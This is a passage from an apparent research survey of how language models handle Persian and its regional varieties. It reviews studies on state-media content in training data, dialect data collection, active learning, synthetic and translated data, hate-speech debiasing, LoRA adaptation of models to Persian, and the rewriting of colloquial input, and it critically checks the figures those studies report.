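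To test whether such text changes a model's answers, they continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an older open model with little Chinese in its training data. After training on 6,400 articles scripted by the state, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a similar but smaller effect. Unlike the observations of chatbots in use, this experiment varied the training text, so it can link the text to the answers.

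The behaviour of commercial models was consistent with this. Waight and colleagues report on the project's website that nine people compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, and found the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, that the researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

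The experiments on training text did not cover Persian. A wider comparison covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers, and found that models gave more favourable answers about governments with less press freedom. If Dari and Tajik count as Persian, Iran would only just qualify, with 65 million native speakers, or about 71% of the world total. Even if Iran is among the 37, a correlation across countries would not show how much Iranian state media affects answers in Persian.

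In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb2 for pages from state-owned or state-influenced outlets, a category that includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. These outlets supplied 5.9% of the Pashto pages, which put Pashto among the 14 languages with the highest shares. Persian was not on that list, so its share was below 5.1%, the lowest on the list. Only 31% of the Pashto state media pages came from outlets classed as government-controlled, and since 2025 that class has included the US-funded Voice of America.

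Counting pages by website probably misses most state-produced text, because other sites copy it. Li and colleagues found that state media sites supply 0.2% of Chinese pages, about an eighth of the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found by matching passages. The two studies used different collections, but Waight and colleagues also found that only 12% of their matching documents came from known government or news sites. The Persian figure could be too low for the same reason.

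The August test by Gazzetta and Factnameh examined the answers that reach Persian users, but could not show whether those answers drew on training text or web search. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 88 of the 1,152 answers (7.6%) as aligned with the Iranian state's account. Of those, 63 answered prompts written in the state's vocabulary, such as one that asked how Iran's enemies had exploited an event. No human checked the ratings, and a quarter of the answers were to English prompts.

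When all seven models used the same search engine, Exa, 31% to 33% of each model's citations went to outlets funded by foreign governments, such as BBC Persian and Radio Farda, and less than 16% went to sources linked to Iran. The models' average political ratings were also nearly the same, between 2.42 and 2.50 on a scale from 0 to 3. The five models tested with their own search engines ranged from 2.42 to 2.61. Much of the difference between chatbots on Iranian politics therefore seems to come from the search engine, which a company can change without retraining the model.

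## Trials of adding or rebalancing data

If missing data causes a performance gap, adding that data should shrink the gap, so each trial also tests the cause. The result is clear only with the right controls. Researchers have to compare training on the new data with training on an equal amount of other data, because more text of any kind often helps. They also need to take test items from a different source than the training items and check whether performance on the standard variety got worse.

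The remedy also has to suit the problem. Mortazavi and colleagues argue that a lack of raw text calls for collecting more, a lack of labels calls for annotation, an inaccessible dataset calls for work on licences and distribution, and an unreliable benchmark calls for a redesign. Regional Persian has all of these problems except perhaps inaccessible datasets, since there is so little data to distribute.

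### Searching the web for regional text

Jafari and colleagues searched the web for text in ten of the 14 Iranic varieties in their test. GPT-5 wrote search terms for each variety, including alternative spellings and colloquial forms. It then picked out sentences from the results that seemed to be in the variety, along with any translations. Native speakers judged whether each sentence belonged to the variety and whether the translation was correct.

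| Variety | Sentences found | Valid | Translation correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khorasani | 1,216 | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Dezfuli | 764 | 99.7% | 85.6% |
| Kalhori | 403 | 99.5% | 25.3% |
| Yazdi | 697 | 98.3% | 97.0% |
| Esfahani | 294 | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Hazaragi | 383 | 80.9% | 58.5% |
| Tonekaboni | 437 | 79.9% | 64.1% |
| Shirazi | 563 | 65.2% | 71.0% |
| Semnani | 470 | 60.2% | 58.5% |
| Luri | 1,040 | 31.5% | 31.6% |

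The search found about 4,900 valid sentences across all ten varieties, which is plenty for a test but very little for training. At 20 tokens per sentence, they would total about 100,000 tokens, a tenth of the smallest dataset in Chang and colleagues' experiments.

The percentages measure how often GPT-5 was right, not how much text exists. About 700 of its 1,040 Luri sentences were not valid Luri. Luri may be rare online, but GPT-5 may also be bad at telling it from neighbouring varieties. If so, the tool for finding scarce text has the same weakness that the text is supposed to fix. Some of the rejected Shirazi sentences were probably ordinary Persian, since there were more correct translations than valid sentences.

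Jafari and colleagues found almost nothing online in Zoroastrian Dari, an unwritten language. To fill such gaps, they recruited volunteers through LinkedIn and community networks to gather short everyday texts from Facebook, Twitter/X and forums, or to write examples themselves. The volunteers were unpaid, but those who contributed a lot became co-authors. People with LinkedIn accounts probably write standard Persian well, and their Semnani may be closer to Persian than an elderly villager's.

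For the final test, the researchers picked 100 sentences, one on each of ten topics from each of ten languages and varieties. Speakers translated each sentence into the other languages and varieties, so roughly 90 of the 100 sentences in a given variety are translations. Translators tend to follow the wording of the original, so people's own messages may differ more from standard Persian than the test sentences do.

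The researchers lost a small part of the annotations because of internet blackouts in Iran. They give no dates, but the paper appeared in March 2026, so the nationwide blackout of January 2026 is the most likely cause. They plan to add the missing labels once they can reach everyone again.

### Labelling only the most useful examples

*Active learning* tries to save annotators' time. A model trains on a few labelled examples, looks through the unlabelled ones and picks those it is least sure about. People label only these, the model trains again, and the cycle repeats. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy:

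$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gives each possible label. If it gives a review 40% for positive, 35% for neutral and 25% for negative, the entropy is 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three labels. A review with 95%, 4% and 1% has an entropy of 0.22. Only the first review would go to an annotator.

*Optimizing Annotation Effort Using Active Learning Strategies* (Ashrafi Asli, Sabeti and colleagues, 2020) introduced MirasOpinion, a collection of 93,868 Persian shopping reviews that users labelled through a Telegram bot, and tested active learning on it. The model started with 1,000 random reviews and chose 1,000 more in each round. The best method sorted the reviews into ten topics by vocabulary, then took the reviews the model was least certain about from each topic, in proportion to the topic's size.

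A small neural network trained on all the labels had an F1 score of 78%. With the topic method, it reached that score using 14% of the labels. Its score peaked at 80% with 39% of the labels and fell as more were added.

These figures probably make active learning look better than it is. Learning curves flatten, so most labels in a large collection add little, however people choose them. In the invented review-sorting program from earlier, whose error was 0.10 + 2/√*n*, randomly cutting 75,000 examples to 10,500 raises the error only from 10.7% to 12.0%. The 80% peak is also the best of about 75 rounds, some of which were bound to score well by chance. A fair test would compare active learning with a random sample of the same size.

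Newer studies that make this comparison have mixed results. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) tested four selection methods on hate speech from TikTok. None reliably beat random choice, though entropy usually came out slightly ahead. *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (2026) found that active learning did worse than random choice for translation with few examples. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) found that combining active learning with clustering cut the labels needed by up to 27.6% in Icelandic and 18.1% in Turkish, and raised F1 by up to 4 points in Maltese. These are the best cases, but the languages, like Persian, have less data than English.

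Active learning also needs a large pool of unlabelled text to choose from. The web search found only about 370 valid Shirazi sentences, so it would be simpler to label them all. People often disagree about the examples a model is uncertain about, and agreement between annotators in the Iranic test was only 0.38 on Shirazi sentiment. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) found that methods designed for imperfect annotators generally outperform those that assume every label is correct.

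The method could still help a rare variety in a mixed pool. If a model's predictions for Shirazi reviews were uncertain, the method would select those reviews for annotation more often than random choice would. Nobody seems to have tested this in Persian.

The effort of setting up active learning may cancel the savings. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of researchers and practitioners, found that complicated set-up, uncertain savings and poor tools still discourage its use, as they did in a survey more than 15 years earlier. Having a language model label everything is another, cheaper option. In the TikTok study, classifiers trained on 25,000 comments labelled by a GPT model did best on three of four base models, at about a tenth of the cost of human labels. Such labels may be unreliable for Semnani or Luri, as with the machine-labelled Kurdish data.

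### Generated and translated data

Models can also write the examples, as GPT-4o did for the Persian test PARSE. Mozafari and colleagues divided the test's 10,800 questions into 18 groups by format, type of reasoning and subtype, and gave each group its own prompt. GPT-4o wrote 30 questions at a time, ten easy, ten medium and ten hard, because larger batches lowered quality. The researchers then removed duplicates, questions that broke their group's rules and phrases that read like literal translations.

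Twelve native speakers rated 1,080 of the questions from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.4 for lack of ambiguity, 4.7 for readability and 4.4 for correctness. The correctness average does not show how many questions have a wrong answer, and one set of results suggests that some do. The largest versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 in the test all scored between 56% and 58% on yes/no questions that compare things over several steps, whatever the prompt. They scored at least 93% on simple multi-step questions. The models may share a weakness, but a faulty answer key is a likely reason for three models from different companies to get nearly the same low score.

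Mozafari's team also used 8,640 of the questions to fine-tune Llama 3 8B and its Persian version, Dorna, and tested both on the other 2,160. Both models improved substantially, but GPT-4o wrote the training and test questions, so the models could have improved by learning patterns in its questions and the expected answer format.

In this test, when multi-step factual questions had no answer and the instructions were in English, Llama 3 8B scored 1% without worked examples and 98% with a few. As in the entity recognition tests on Gemma 2, the examples mostly showed the model what format to use, and fine-tuning probably did the same. A test written by Iranians would show how much of the improvement was in Persian or reasoning.

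The same problem affects a larger trial on English dialects, *DialectLLM* (2026), which fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B on about 365,000 examples from synthetic dialogues. On the first turn of a dialogue, accuracy rose from 30% to about 90%, above that of the leading models tested. In one task, Qwen3-8B scored 47% when trained on 1.2% of the examples and 93% when trained on 10%. No seed word (a word used to generate a dialogue) appeared in both the training and test data, which rules out simple memorisation. But the same process generated both sets, so the models may have learned how a generator imitates dialect, which may differ from how real speakers write.

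Machine translation is a cheap source of training data, since English has plenty of instructions and answers to translate, but the translations are usually in the prestige variety. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025) tested models on idioms from Quebec. None of the eight French models was among the best, and four did worse than guessing on at least one benchmark. Two of the eight, Chocolatine and French-Alpaca, had trained on English text machine-translated into the French of France. Another model, Lucie, had trained on data collected in France and had also seen no Quebec French, so translation is not the only reason for the weak results.

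English instructions translated into Persian would likewise teach a model formal Iranian Persian. They would contain few examples of *pohantoon* or *migam*, and their medical advice would follow Western rather than Iranian guidelines on tetanus. Translation can therefore improve scores on standard Persian exams without narrowing the regional gap, and can even widen it.

### Rebalancing a hate-speech dataset

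Some datasets are large enough but unbalanced. In *Persian offensive language detection*, Kebriaei, Homayouni and colleagues (2023) labelled 38,000 Persian tweets as inoffensive, offensive or hateful. Only about 3.5% of Persian tweets are offensive, so labelling a random sample would have wasted most of the annotators' time. The researchers instead searched for insults and for names of groups, including Iran's ethnic groups, cities and villages. This made half the tweets in the dataset offensive, but it also made many group names more common in offensive tweets than in the others. A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat a group's name as an insult.

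To measure this, they used the *false positive rate* (FPR), the share of inoffensive tweets that a classifier wrongly marks as offensive. The false positive equality difference adds up how far the rate for tweets with each word *t* is from the overall rate:

$$\text{FPED} = \sum_t \left|\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t\right|$$

If the classifier wrongly flags 10% of all inoffensive tweets but 40% of those that name a certain group, the group's name adds 0.30. Experts proposed 268 words, and the researchers kept the 51 with a difference above 0.15.

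Their other measure, pAUCED, is based on the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random offensive tweet a higher score than a random inoffensive one. It therefore does not depend on the score threshold for labeling a tweet offensive. For each word, the researchers calculated the AUC on a set in which half the tweets contained that word, then added up the differences from the overall AUC. Lower values are better for both measures.

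They then added inoffensive tweets that contained the 51 words and retrained the classifiers. The table shows the results for the four pretrained models before and after retraining.

| Model | F1 | FPED | pAUCED |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.892 → 0.895 | 13.82 → 10.76 | 7.84 → 5.12 |
| ParsBERT | 0.863 → 0.861 | 11.41 → 9.21 | 5.42 → 5.78 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.893 → 0.897 | 11.45 → 13.56 | 3.44 → 2.34 |
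| BERTweet-FA | 0.903 → 0.902 | 14.30 → 11.21 | 3.53 → 2.11 |

Rebalancing lowered F1 by at most 0.2 points, and two models improved slightly. Both bias measures fell for mBERT and BERTweet-FA, but the other two models each got worse on one measure. (These results come from the paper's table. Its discussion names different models as the exceptions.) BERTweet-FA had the largest fall in FPED, but its average gap per word was still 22 points, down from 28.

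Some of the fall in FPED may not come from fairer treatment. BERTweet-FA wrongly flagged more tweets overall after the change, which brought the overall rate closer to the high rates for the 51 words. That lowers FPED even if tweets with those words fare no better. If all 51 rates are above the overall one, each extra point in the overall rate lowers FPED by 0.51. The overall rate would have to rise by 6 points to explain the whole fall of 3.09, so this is probably only part of the reason. The researchers also chose the 51 words because BERTweet-FA did badly on them in the test set, then measured the improvement on the same data. Some of those bad results were due to chance and would have shrunk with any retraining.

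The added tweets had no human labels. The researchers assumed that a tweet was inoffensive if it contained none of the insults on their list. A politely worded demand to expel Afghans would pass that filter, and the classifier would learn to label such tweets inoffensive.

The same study tested how BERTweet-FA performs when offensive tweets are scarce in the training data. F1 was 0.903 when they made up 20% to 40% of the data and about 0.89 when they made up 1% to 20%. It fell substantially only when they made up less than 1%, or about 200 tweets, where it was 0.767, mostly because the classifier missed more offensive tweets.

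### Adding dialect data to training

The most direct trial is to train a model on dialect and see whether the gap closes. Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, did this with 20 Japanese dialects. Their systems combined Whisper's speech encoder with a language model and translated spoken Japanese into English. They measured *robustness*:

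$$\text{robustness} = \frac{\text{score on dialect}}{\text{score on standard}}$$

A value of 1 means no gap. With BLEU as the score, the four systems started between 0.64 and 0.78 on speech.

The researchers then added about 2,500 dialect recordings, less than 0.1% of the total, to about three million standard ones. The dialect recordings came from two groups of speakers who read different sentences, and the researchers trained each model on one group's recordings and tested it on the other's. Robustness improved for most dialects, even though the tested dialects were mostly absent from the training data, which suggests that data from some dialects can help with others. If the same is true of Persian, recordings from Isfahan might help with Yazdi.

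Robustness can also rise because the standard score falls. For example, a model that scores 22 on dialect and 30 on the standard has a robustness of 0.73. If its standard score drops to 28, its robustness rises to 0.79 with no change in the dialect score. In this study, BLEU scores for standard Japanese moved by up to 2 points in either direction but improved on average.

The result is harder to interpret because real people spoke the dialect sentences in the tests, while a speech synthesiser read the standard ones. The added training data also came from the same collection as the dialect tests, so the models may have become better at handling that collection's microphones and speaking style as well as dialect.

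*Dialect-Robust Speech Language Models with Synthetic Pseudo-Dialect Augmentation* (Mitsumori, Mizumoto and Fujita, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, includes the missing control. The researchers had a language model rewrite standard sentences in dialect and a standard-language synthesiser read them aloud. As the control, they instead added the same number of synthetic recordings in the standard language. The table gives BLEU scores for translating real dialect speech into English.

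| Synthetic speech added | Japanese | Swiss German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2 | 22.4 | 11.6 |
| Standard | 25.4 | 31.6 | 11.7 |
| Dialect | 26.2 | 32.5 | 11.7 |

The Swiss German score rose by 10 points in total, but the middle row shows that 9 of those points came from having more speech of any kind. The German models began with 400,000 recordings, compared with about three million for the other two languages, so they had the most to gain from extra data. Dialect speech itself added about 0.9 points in both Japanese and Swiss German and nothing in Chinese. Chinese improved by 4.7 points with the same recordings when the model learned to write out the sentence in standard Mandarin before translating it, so a lack of data was not the main problem there.

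The weakest dialects remained far behind. Morokata, from southern Japan, scored 10.1 with extra standard speech and 12.4 with synthetic dialect. Tsugaru, from the far north, rose from 14.7 to 16.7, while Saitama, near Tokyo, reached 32.0. In one Tsugaru sentence about a red smartphone, the improved model wrote "iPhone" instead of "red". A standard synthesiser can read out dialect words, but it cannot produce a Tsugaru pronunciation. Synthetic Mashhadi speech made with a Tehrani voice would likewise lack the Mashhadi pronunciation.

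Extra text in the standard language can also help models handle written dialects. In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) continued the pretraining of Llama 2 7B on ordinary German, Italian and Arabic web text, without adding dialect corpora. They trained small classifiers on standard examples and tested them on dialects. Across nine tasks, unaltered text raised dialect scores by an average of 2.8 points, and text with random spelling changes (inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped letters) raised them by 4.3. Averaged over every version they tried, scores on the standard varieties also rose by 0.8 points.

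Llama 2 had little training in these languages, so a newer model might gain less. The result still suggests that part of a dialect gap comes from a weak grasp of the language as a whole, and that a model can learn to handle unfamiliar spelling without training on the dialect itself. Developers could apply the same spelling changes to Persian with almost no effort.

Adding dialect data can also force a trade-off when training data is scarce. *Dialect Matters* (2026) tested translation between English and Igala, a Nigerian language. A model trained on 444 sentences from the Idah dialect scored 13.2 BLEU on Idah and between 8.5 and 11.5 on three other dialects, averaging 10.6 across the four. A model trained on 899 sentences, balanced across the dialects, scored 11.7 overall. The paper attributes the higher score to the mixing, but the second model also had twice as much data. A third model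 trained on 444 balanced sentences would have separated the two effects and shown how much the Idah score fell.

Nobody seems to have published such a trial for regional Persian text. The web search by Jafari and colleagues found about 680 correct translations of Yazdi sentences, which is enough for a small one. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of an open model on these and another on 680 more sentences of standard Persian, then test both on new sentences written by people from Yazd and on the same sentences in standard Persian. Equal improvement on Yazdi would mean that the model needed more Persian text in general, while improvement in only the first copy would mean that it needed Yazdi text in particular.

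## Trials of adapting models and rewriting input

Most teams that want a Persian model train an existing model further on Persian. A cheaper approach leaves the model unchanged and rewrites the user's text into a form it handles better, such as standard Persian or English. Both approaches have raised scores, but few trials include the unadapted model or the original text as a baseline, so it is often hard to tell how much of a score is due to the method.

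### How an existing model learns Persian

Developers usually start by training a tokenizer on Persian text and adding its tokens to the model's vocabulary, so that common Persian words no longer break into single letters. Each new token needs two lists of numbers, one that represents it as input and one that the model uses to score it as a possible next token. Both start out random. Developers then continue pretraining the model on raw Persian text, which teaches it what the tokens mean and how Persian sentences fit together, and finish by fine-tuning it on instructions.

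Updating every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory, so many teams use *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes each large weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product it adds to *W*:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank *r* is the width of the thin matrices *A* and *B*, and α scales their contribution. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, *A* and *B* together have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of that number.

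Mahdizadeh Sani, Sadeghi and colleagues (2024), in *Extending LLMs to New Languages*, adapted the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in this way and tested it after each stage. They added about 18,000 Persian tokens and trained only the token lists, first on Persian text and then on Persian sentences followed by their English translations. Asked to continue a sentence saying that Iran is a country in the Middle East, the model repeated the statement back to front. After further pretraining with LoRA, it continued with Iran's area and population. The LoRA matrices had only about 20 million weights, while the token lists, also trained in full, had 408 million.

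They then fine-tuned a version from each stage on the same 382,000 instructions, about half of them in Persian. The score for Persian summaries rose from 0.26 without any Persian pretraining to 0.36 with all of it, and translation into English rose from 0.25 to 0.29. The average for classification tasks was 0.56 at every stage. On multiple-choice questions, all versions scored between 0.26 and 0.29, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. The extra Persian text improved the model's writing but seems to have added little knowledge. The score for English summaries fell from 0.35 to 0.23.

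LoRA saves memory but can reduce accuracy. *Multilingual Language Models in Persian Natural Language Processing Tasks* (Ghasemi and Salimi Sartakhti, 2025) compared it with full fine-tuning on mBERT, which has 177 million weights. For sentiment, LoRA trained 326,000 weights and reached 84.9% accuracy, against 86.7% for full fine-tuning. On entity recognition with 41 labels, LoRA's F1 was 24.6, against 55.1 for full fine-tuning. Both methods used the same learning rate and limit on training rounds, and the LoRA versions showed no sign of overfitting, so longer training might have narrowed that gap.

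### Persian-Phi, an English model taught Persian

Microsoft's Phi-3 mini, the base model for *Persian-Phi*, is a harder starting point because it was built for English. Its tokenizer split the Persian for "Ali went to school with his friends" into 30 tokens, nearly all single letters. The developers trained a set of 5,000 tokens on Persian Wikipedia and added the 4,921 that the model lacked, which reduced the sentence to 14 tokens.

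Before training on ordinary Persian, the developers trained the model on TinyStories, a collection of stories that GPT-4 wrote with the vocabulary of a small child. They translated the stories into Persian with Google Translate and alternated Persian and English paragraphs so that the model could connect new Persian tokens with English words it already knew. This stage used about 500 million tokens and LoRA with a rank of only 4, to disturb the model's English as little as possible. Afterwards the model's perplexity on similar unseen text was 2.45, which means that it gave the correct next token a probability of about 41% on average. This score partly reflects how easy the text is to predict, since the stories are simple and half of each one is a translation of the other half.

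For the main pretraining, the developers started with 75 million Persian web documents. They kept one news agency out of many and removed every document that contained a swear word. After checks for quality and duplicates, 6.1 million documents remained. They also normalised spelling and required documents to contain common conjunctions such as *sepas* ("then"), a mostly written word. These filters probably removed more colloquial and regional writing than formal prose. After adding Wikipedia, they trained the model on 4.7 billion tokens in about 12 days, using LoRA with a rank of 64 on two gaming graphics cards.

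Fine-tuning used 63,000 Persian instructions translated from English and answered by GPT-3.5, plus 50,000 English examples and 30,000 translated sentence pairs. PartAI, the Iranian company behind the Dorna models, then ran the finished model on its public leaderboard of five multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Parameters | Adapted to Persian | Easy school science | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
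| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 billion | No | 78.4% | 50.1% |
| Dorna2 | 8.0 billion | Yes | 75.3% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | No | 71.3% | 45.2% |
| Persian-Phi | 3.9 billion | Yes | 64.7% | 41.5% |
| PersianMind | 6.8 billion | Yes | 58.9% | 39.5% |
| Maral | 7.2 billion | Yes | 44.5% | 31.2% |
| Phi-3 mini | 3.8 billion | No | 36.8% | 30.8% |

The adaptation raised Phi-3's average by nearly 11 points, a large gain for so little computing. But the paper's claim that only Dorna2 did better contradicts its own table, where Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model with no special Persian training, beat Persian-Phi on four of the five tests and Llama 3.1 8B beat it on all five. The paper also puts Persian-Phi at about 80% of Dorna2's performance, while the printed scores give 86%. Both ratios overstate the model's relative performance, because guessing alone earns a large share of both totals.

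The developers did not test the model without the warm-up, which is the paper's main new idea. They say early attempts to skip it were unstable and slow to improve, but give no figures, so the 11 points could come entirely from the 4.7 billion tokens of Persian.

### Whether Persian tuning helps

Results for Persian-tuned models seem to conflict. Arnob and Mahi found that their Persian-tuned Gemma beat small general models on most tasks, but Iranmanesh, Davoudi and colleagues (2026) found in *TARAZ* that six Persian-tuned models did poorly on questions about Iranian culture.

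The cultural questions require short written answers, with no list of options to choose from. One set covers everyday life, such as food and sport. Another consists of stories with a missing element to identify, such as the *tombak*, a goblet-shaped drum, at a New Year celebration. A third covers social norms, such as bargaining in a bazaar. For each set, the table shows the share of answers that matched an accepted answer exactly and the share that GPT-5 classified as having the same meaning as one.

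| Model | Everyday life (exact / judged) | Stories (exact / judged) | Social norms (exact / judged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 79% / 82% | 39% / 60% | 20% / 42% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71% / 74% | 18% / 30% | 13% / 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% / 57% | 12% / 22% | 12% / 27% |
| Phi-4 14B | 25% / 23% | 1% / 4% | 3% / 9% |
| Dorna 8B (Persian-tuned) | 49% / 48% | 7% / 9% | 4% / 15% |
| AVA-Llama 3 8B (Persian-tuned) | 50% / 39% | 5% / 7% | 4% / 16% |
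| Maral 7B (Persian-tuned) | 19% / 20% | – / 33% | 0% / 2% |

Iranmanesh and colleagues prefer a third score, which compares the meanings of answers numerically. On the stories and social norms, however, this score is exactly 5 points higher than GPT-5's in nearly every row. Independent measures would not differ so consistently, so the score is probably a mistake. GPT-5's judgements are not fully reliable either. Maral often produced repetitive or meaningless text, yet GPT-5 accepted a third of its answers about the stories.

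The paper offers three likely reasons for the weak results: the Persian-tuned models learned from machine-translated text, they are much smaller than the best general models, and instruction tuning teaches the form of an answer more than it adds knowledge. The trial was not designed to test any of these.

Size clearly matters, since Gemma 2 27B beat every Persian-tuned model on everyday life, but it does not alone determine the ranking. Phi-4, a general model with 14 billion parameters, scored below the 8-billion-parameter Dorna on all three sets. Dorna also matched the exact answer on everyday life slightly more often than Llama 3.1 70B, although the larger model scored higher when GPT-5 judged the answers. Iranmanesh and colleagues included no general model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which they would need to separate the effect of Persian tuning from that of size.

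Sakhaeirad and colleagues include such a pair in their study of Iranian customs, published in SilkRoadNLP's *The First Workshop on NLP and LLMs for the Iranian Language Family* (2026). Llama 3.1 8B rejected 73% of the stories in which people broke a custom. Dorna2, the same model after Persian training, rejected 30%. With 81 such stories, chance cannot explain a drop of 43 points. Llama is also stricter in general, so part of the drop comes from Dorna2 accepting stories more readily. But Dorna2 accepted only 84% to 92% of the stories showing correct behaviour, so it judged at most 61% of all the stories correctly. Llama would do better than that if it accepted half of the stories showing correct behaviour.

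The two models are the same size, so size cannot be the reason. Sakhaeirad and colleagues blame continued pretraining on Persian text, but they did not test that stage separately from the instruction tuning. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe the original Dorna as a model fine-tuned on Persian instructions. A model trained on thousands of helpful answers and few refusals could well learn to agree too easily, whatever the language.

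The evidence on translated data is weaker. Maral was trained on machine-translated instructions and has some of the lowest scores, but it also started from an older model than Dorna did. A fair test would fine-tune one model on translated instructions and a copy of it on the same number of instructions written by Iranians. There is better evidence that instruction tuning adds little knowledge. In the work of Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues, multiple-choice scores stayed close to guessing after tuning on 382,000 instructions.

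The two studies conflict mostly because they used different models for comparison. Arnob and Mahi compared their Gemma with small Qwen and Bloomz models on general language tasks, while Iranmanesh and colleagues compared 7-billion-parameter models with some of the best systems available on knowledge of Iran. Neither study included the same model before Persian tuning. The leaderboard results do include both versions of some models. Phi-3, which was weak in Persian, gained 11 points after tuning, while Llama 3.1, which was already fairly good, scored 2 points lower. Tuning may therefore help most when the starting model is weakest in Persian, though this rests on only two pairs.

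### Rewriting colloquial Persian

Rewriting the input avoids retraining the main model. In 2020, Rasooli and colleagues had no paired colloquial and standard Persian sentences to train on, so they created them using more than 300 rules that turn standard forms into colloquial ones, such as *beravam* ("that I go") into *beram*. They applied the rules to Wikipedia and literary text, skipping each change 10% of the time because people mix the two styles. They then trained a translation model to turn the colloquial versions back into standard Persian.

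A model trained to rewrite colloquial sentences in standard form raised BLEU against a human's standard version from 46.4 with no rewriting to 62.8 on real colloquial sentences, only about a point above an existing rule-based tool (61.7). The model occasionally inserted an irrelevant word. Standardising the film subtitles used to train an English-to-Persian translator raised its BLEU on classic fiction from 2.8 to 3.6, but both scores are too low for usable translation.

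In *HarfoSokhan*, Jahad Sarvestani, Ramezanian and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate to translate six million colloquial Persian sentences, mostly from film subtitles, into English and back. This tends to remove colloquial forms and keep the meaning. Native speakers also wrote standard versions of 12,000 sentences by hand. The researchers trained a small Persian GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on both sets of sentence pairs.

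Ten native speakers ranked the output of six systems without knowing which was which. They put the GPT-2 rewriter first 43% of the time, GPT-3.5 first 20.5% and Farsiyar, a rule-based tool, first 18%. BLEU gave the opposite order, with 69.7 for Farsiyar and 33.8 for GPT-2, because Farsiyar stays closer to the original wording. For example, Farsiyar changed one word of the colloquial *u dāre mire* ("he is going") to produce *u dāre miravad*, which is still half colloquial, while GPT-2 produced the fully formal *u dar hāl-e raftan ast*.

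The GPT-2 rewriter made other kinds of errors. It repeated words and changed the surname of a painter called Farshchiyan, presumably because it treated the unfamiliar name as a colloquial form. The judges preferred GPT-3.5 on sentences longer than 150 characters. A rewriter that alters names would be dangerous in an asylum statement or a medical note, where the original model might have copied the name correctly.

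To see whether rewriting helps other software, the researchers had GPT-2 and GPT-4o rewrite informal reviews and news items, then gave the results to a Persian classifier. Its accuracy on sentiment was 85.1% with GPT-2's rewrites and 83.3% with GPT-4o's, and on news topics it was 74.6% and 71.4%. The researchers report drawing 150 items for each task, but these percentages are impossible with 150 items. The percentages fit 114 reviews and either 63 or 126 news items, so GPT-2's lead amounts to two reviews and two or four news items. The paper gives no score for the original text, so the trial cannot show whether rewriting helped.

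Mortazavi and colleagues caution that HarfoSokhan's paired sentences do not fully represent how people write colloquial Persian. Subtitles mostly follow Tehran speech, as did the 2020 rules. There are no published results for either rewriter on Shirazi or Hazaragi, and a system that mistakes a painter's surname for slang might also mistake a regional word for slang.

### Converting Tajik and translating into English

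Tajik looks like an easier case, because most of the work is changing one alphabet into another. *TajPersLexon* trained a small model on 32,000 of its word pairs, and the model got 1.2% of the characters wrong on new pairs, compared with 27.3% for a table of letter correspondences. But the dataset lists inflected forms of a word as separate entries, so some test words were probably other forms of words in the training data.

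Another result in the paper is hard to believe. Researchers gave each system a Tajik word and asked it to find the Persian equivalent among about 1,000 candidates. BM25, which searches for shared words, succeeded 98.5% of the time, although the Cyrillic and Perso-Arabic scripts share no letters. The index may have contained the Tajik forms too, which would make the search trivial. This would not affect the character error rate, which does not depend on the index.

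Single words are also easier to transliterate than sentences. *ParsTranslit*, trained on every available kind of paired text, reports a character error rate of 4% from Tajik to Perso-Arabic. If errors fell at random, about 18% of five-letter words would contain one (1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.18). The true share is probably lower because real errors tend to cluster in names and rare words.

Converting Tajik to Perso-Arabic script can lose the *ezafe*, a linking *-e* that Tajik spelling writes and Perso-Arabic spelling usually omits. *Connecting the Persian-speaking World through Transliteration* notes that some paired data cannot capture features like this, which span several words. In *A Systematic Benchmark of Machine Transliteration Models for the Tajik-Farsi Language Pair* (2026), even the best converter dropped the mark from *cheshm-e mast* ("drunken eye"). A native speaker would still understand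 the phrase, but a model reading the converted text has to infer a link that the Tajik text spelled out.

None of these papers fed the converted text to a chatbot, so it is unknown how much conversion would improve the very low Tajik translation scores that Arnob and Mahi recorded. Conversion also does not change Tajik vocabulary.

Translating the whole question into English goes further. The Iranian medical exam in effect tested this, since a strong model had translated the questions. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 18 points higher on the English versions, so a weak model can benefit a great deal if a strong one translates for it. For a model at the level of GPT-4.1, which did slightly worse in English, translation mostly adds a chance of error.

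Translation can also remove the clue that a question is about Iran, as it did with the tetanus vaccine. The effect was larger on TaarofBench, a test of *taarof*, the Iranian etiquette of offering and politely refusing. According to results cited by Iranmanesh and colleagues, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 scored 25 to 33 points higher when prompted in Persian than in English.

### What rewriting does to the user's variety

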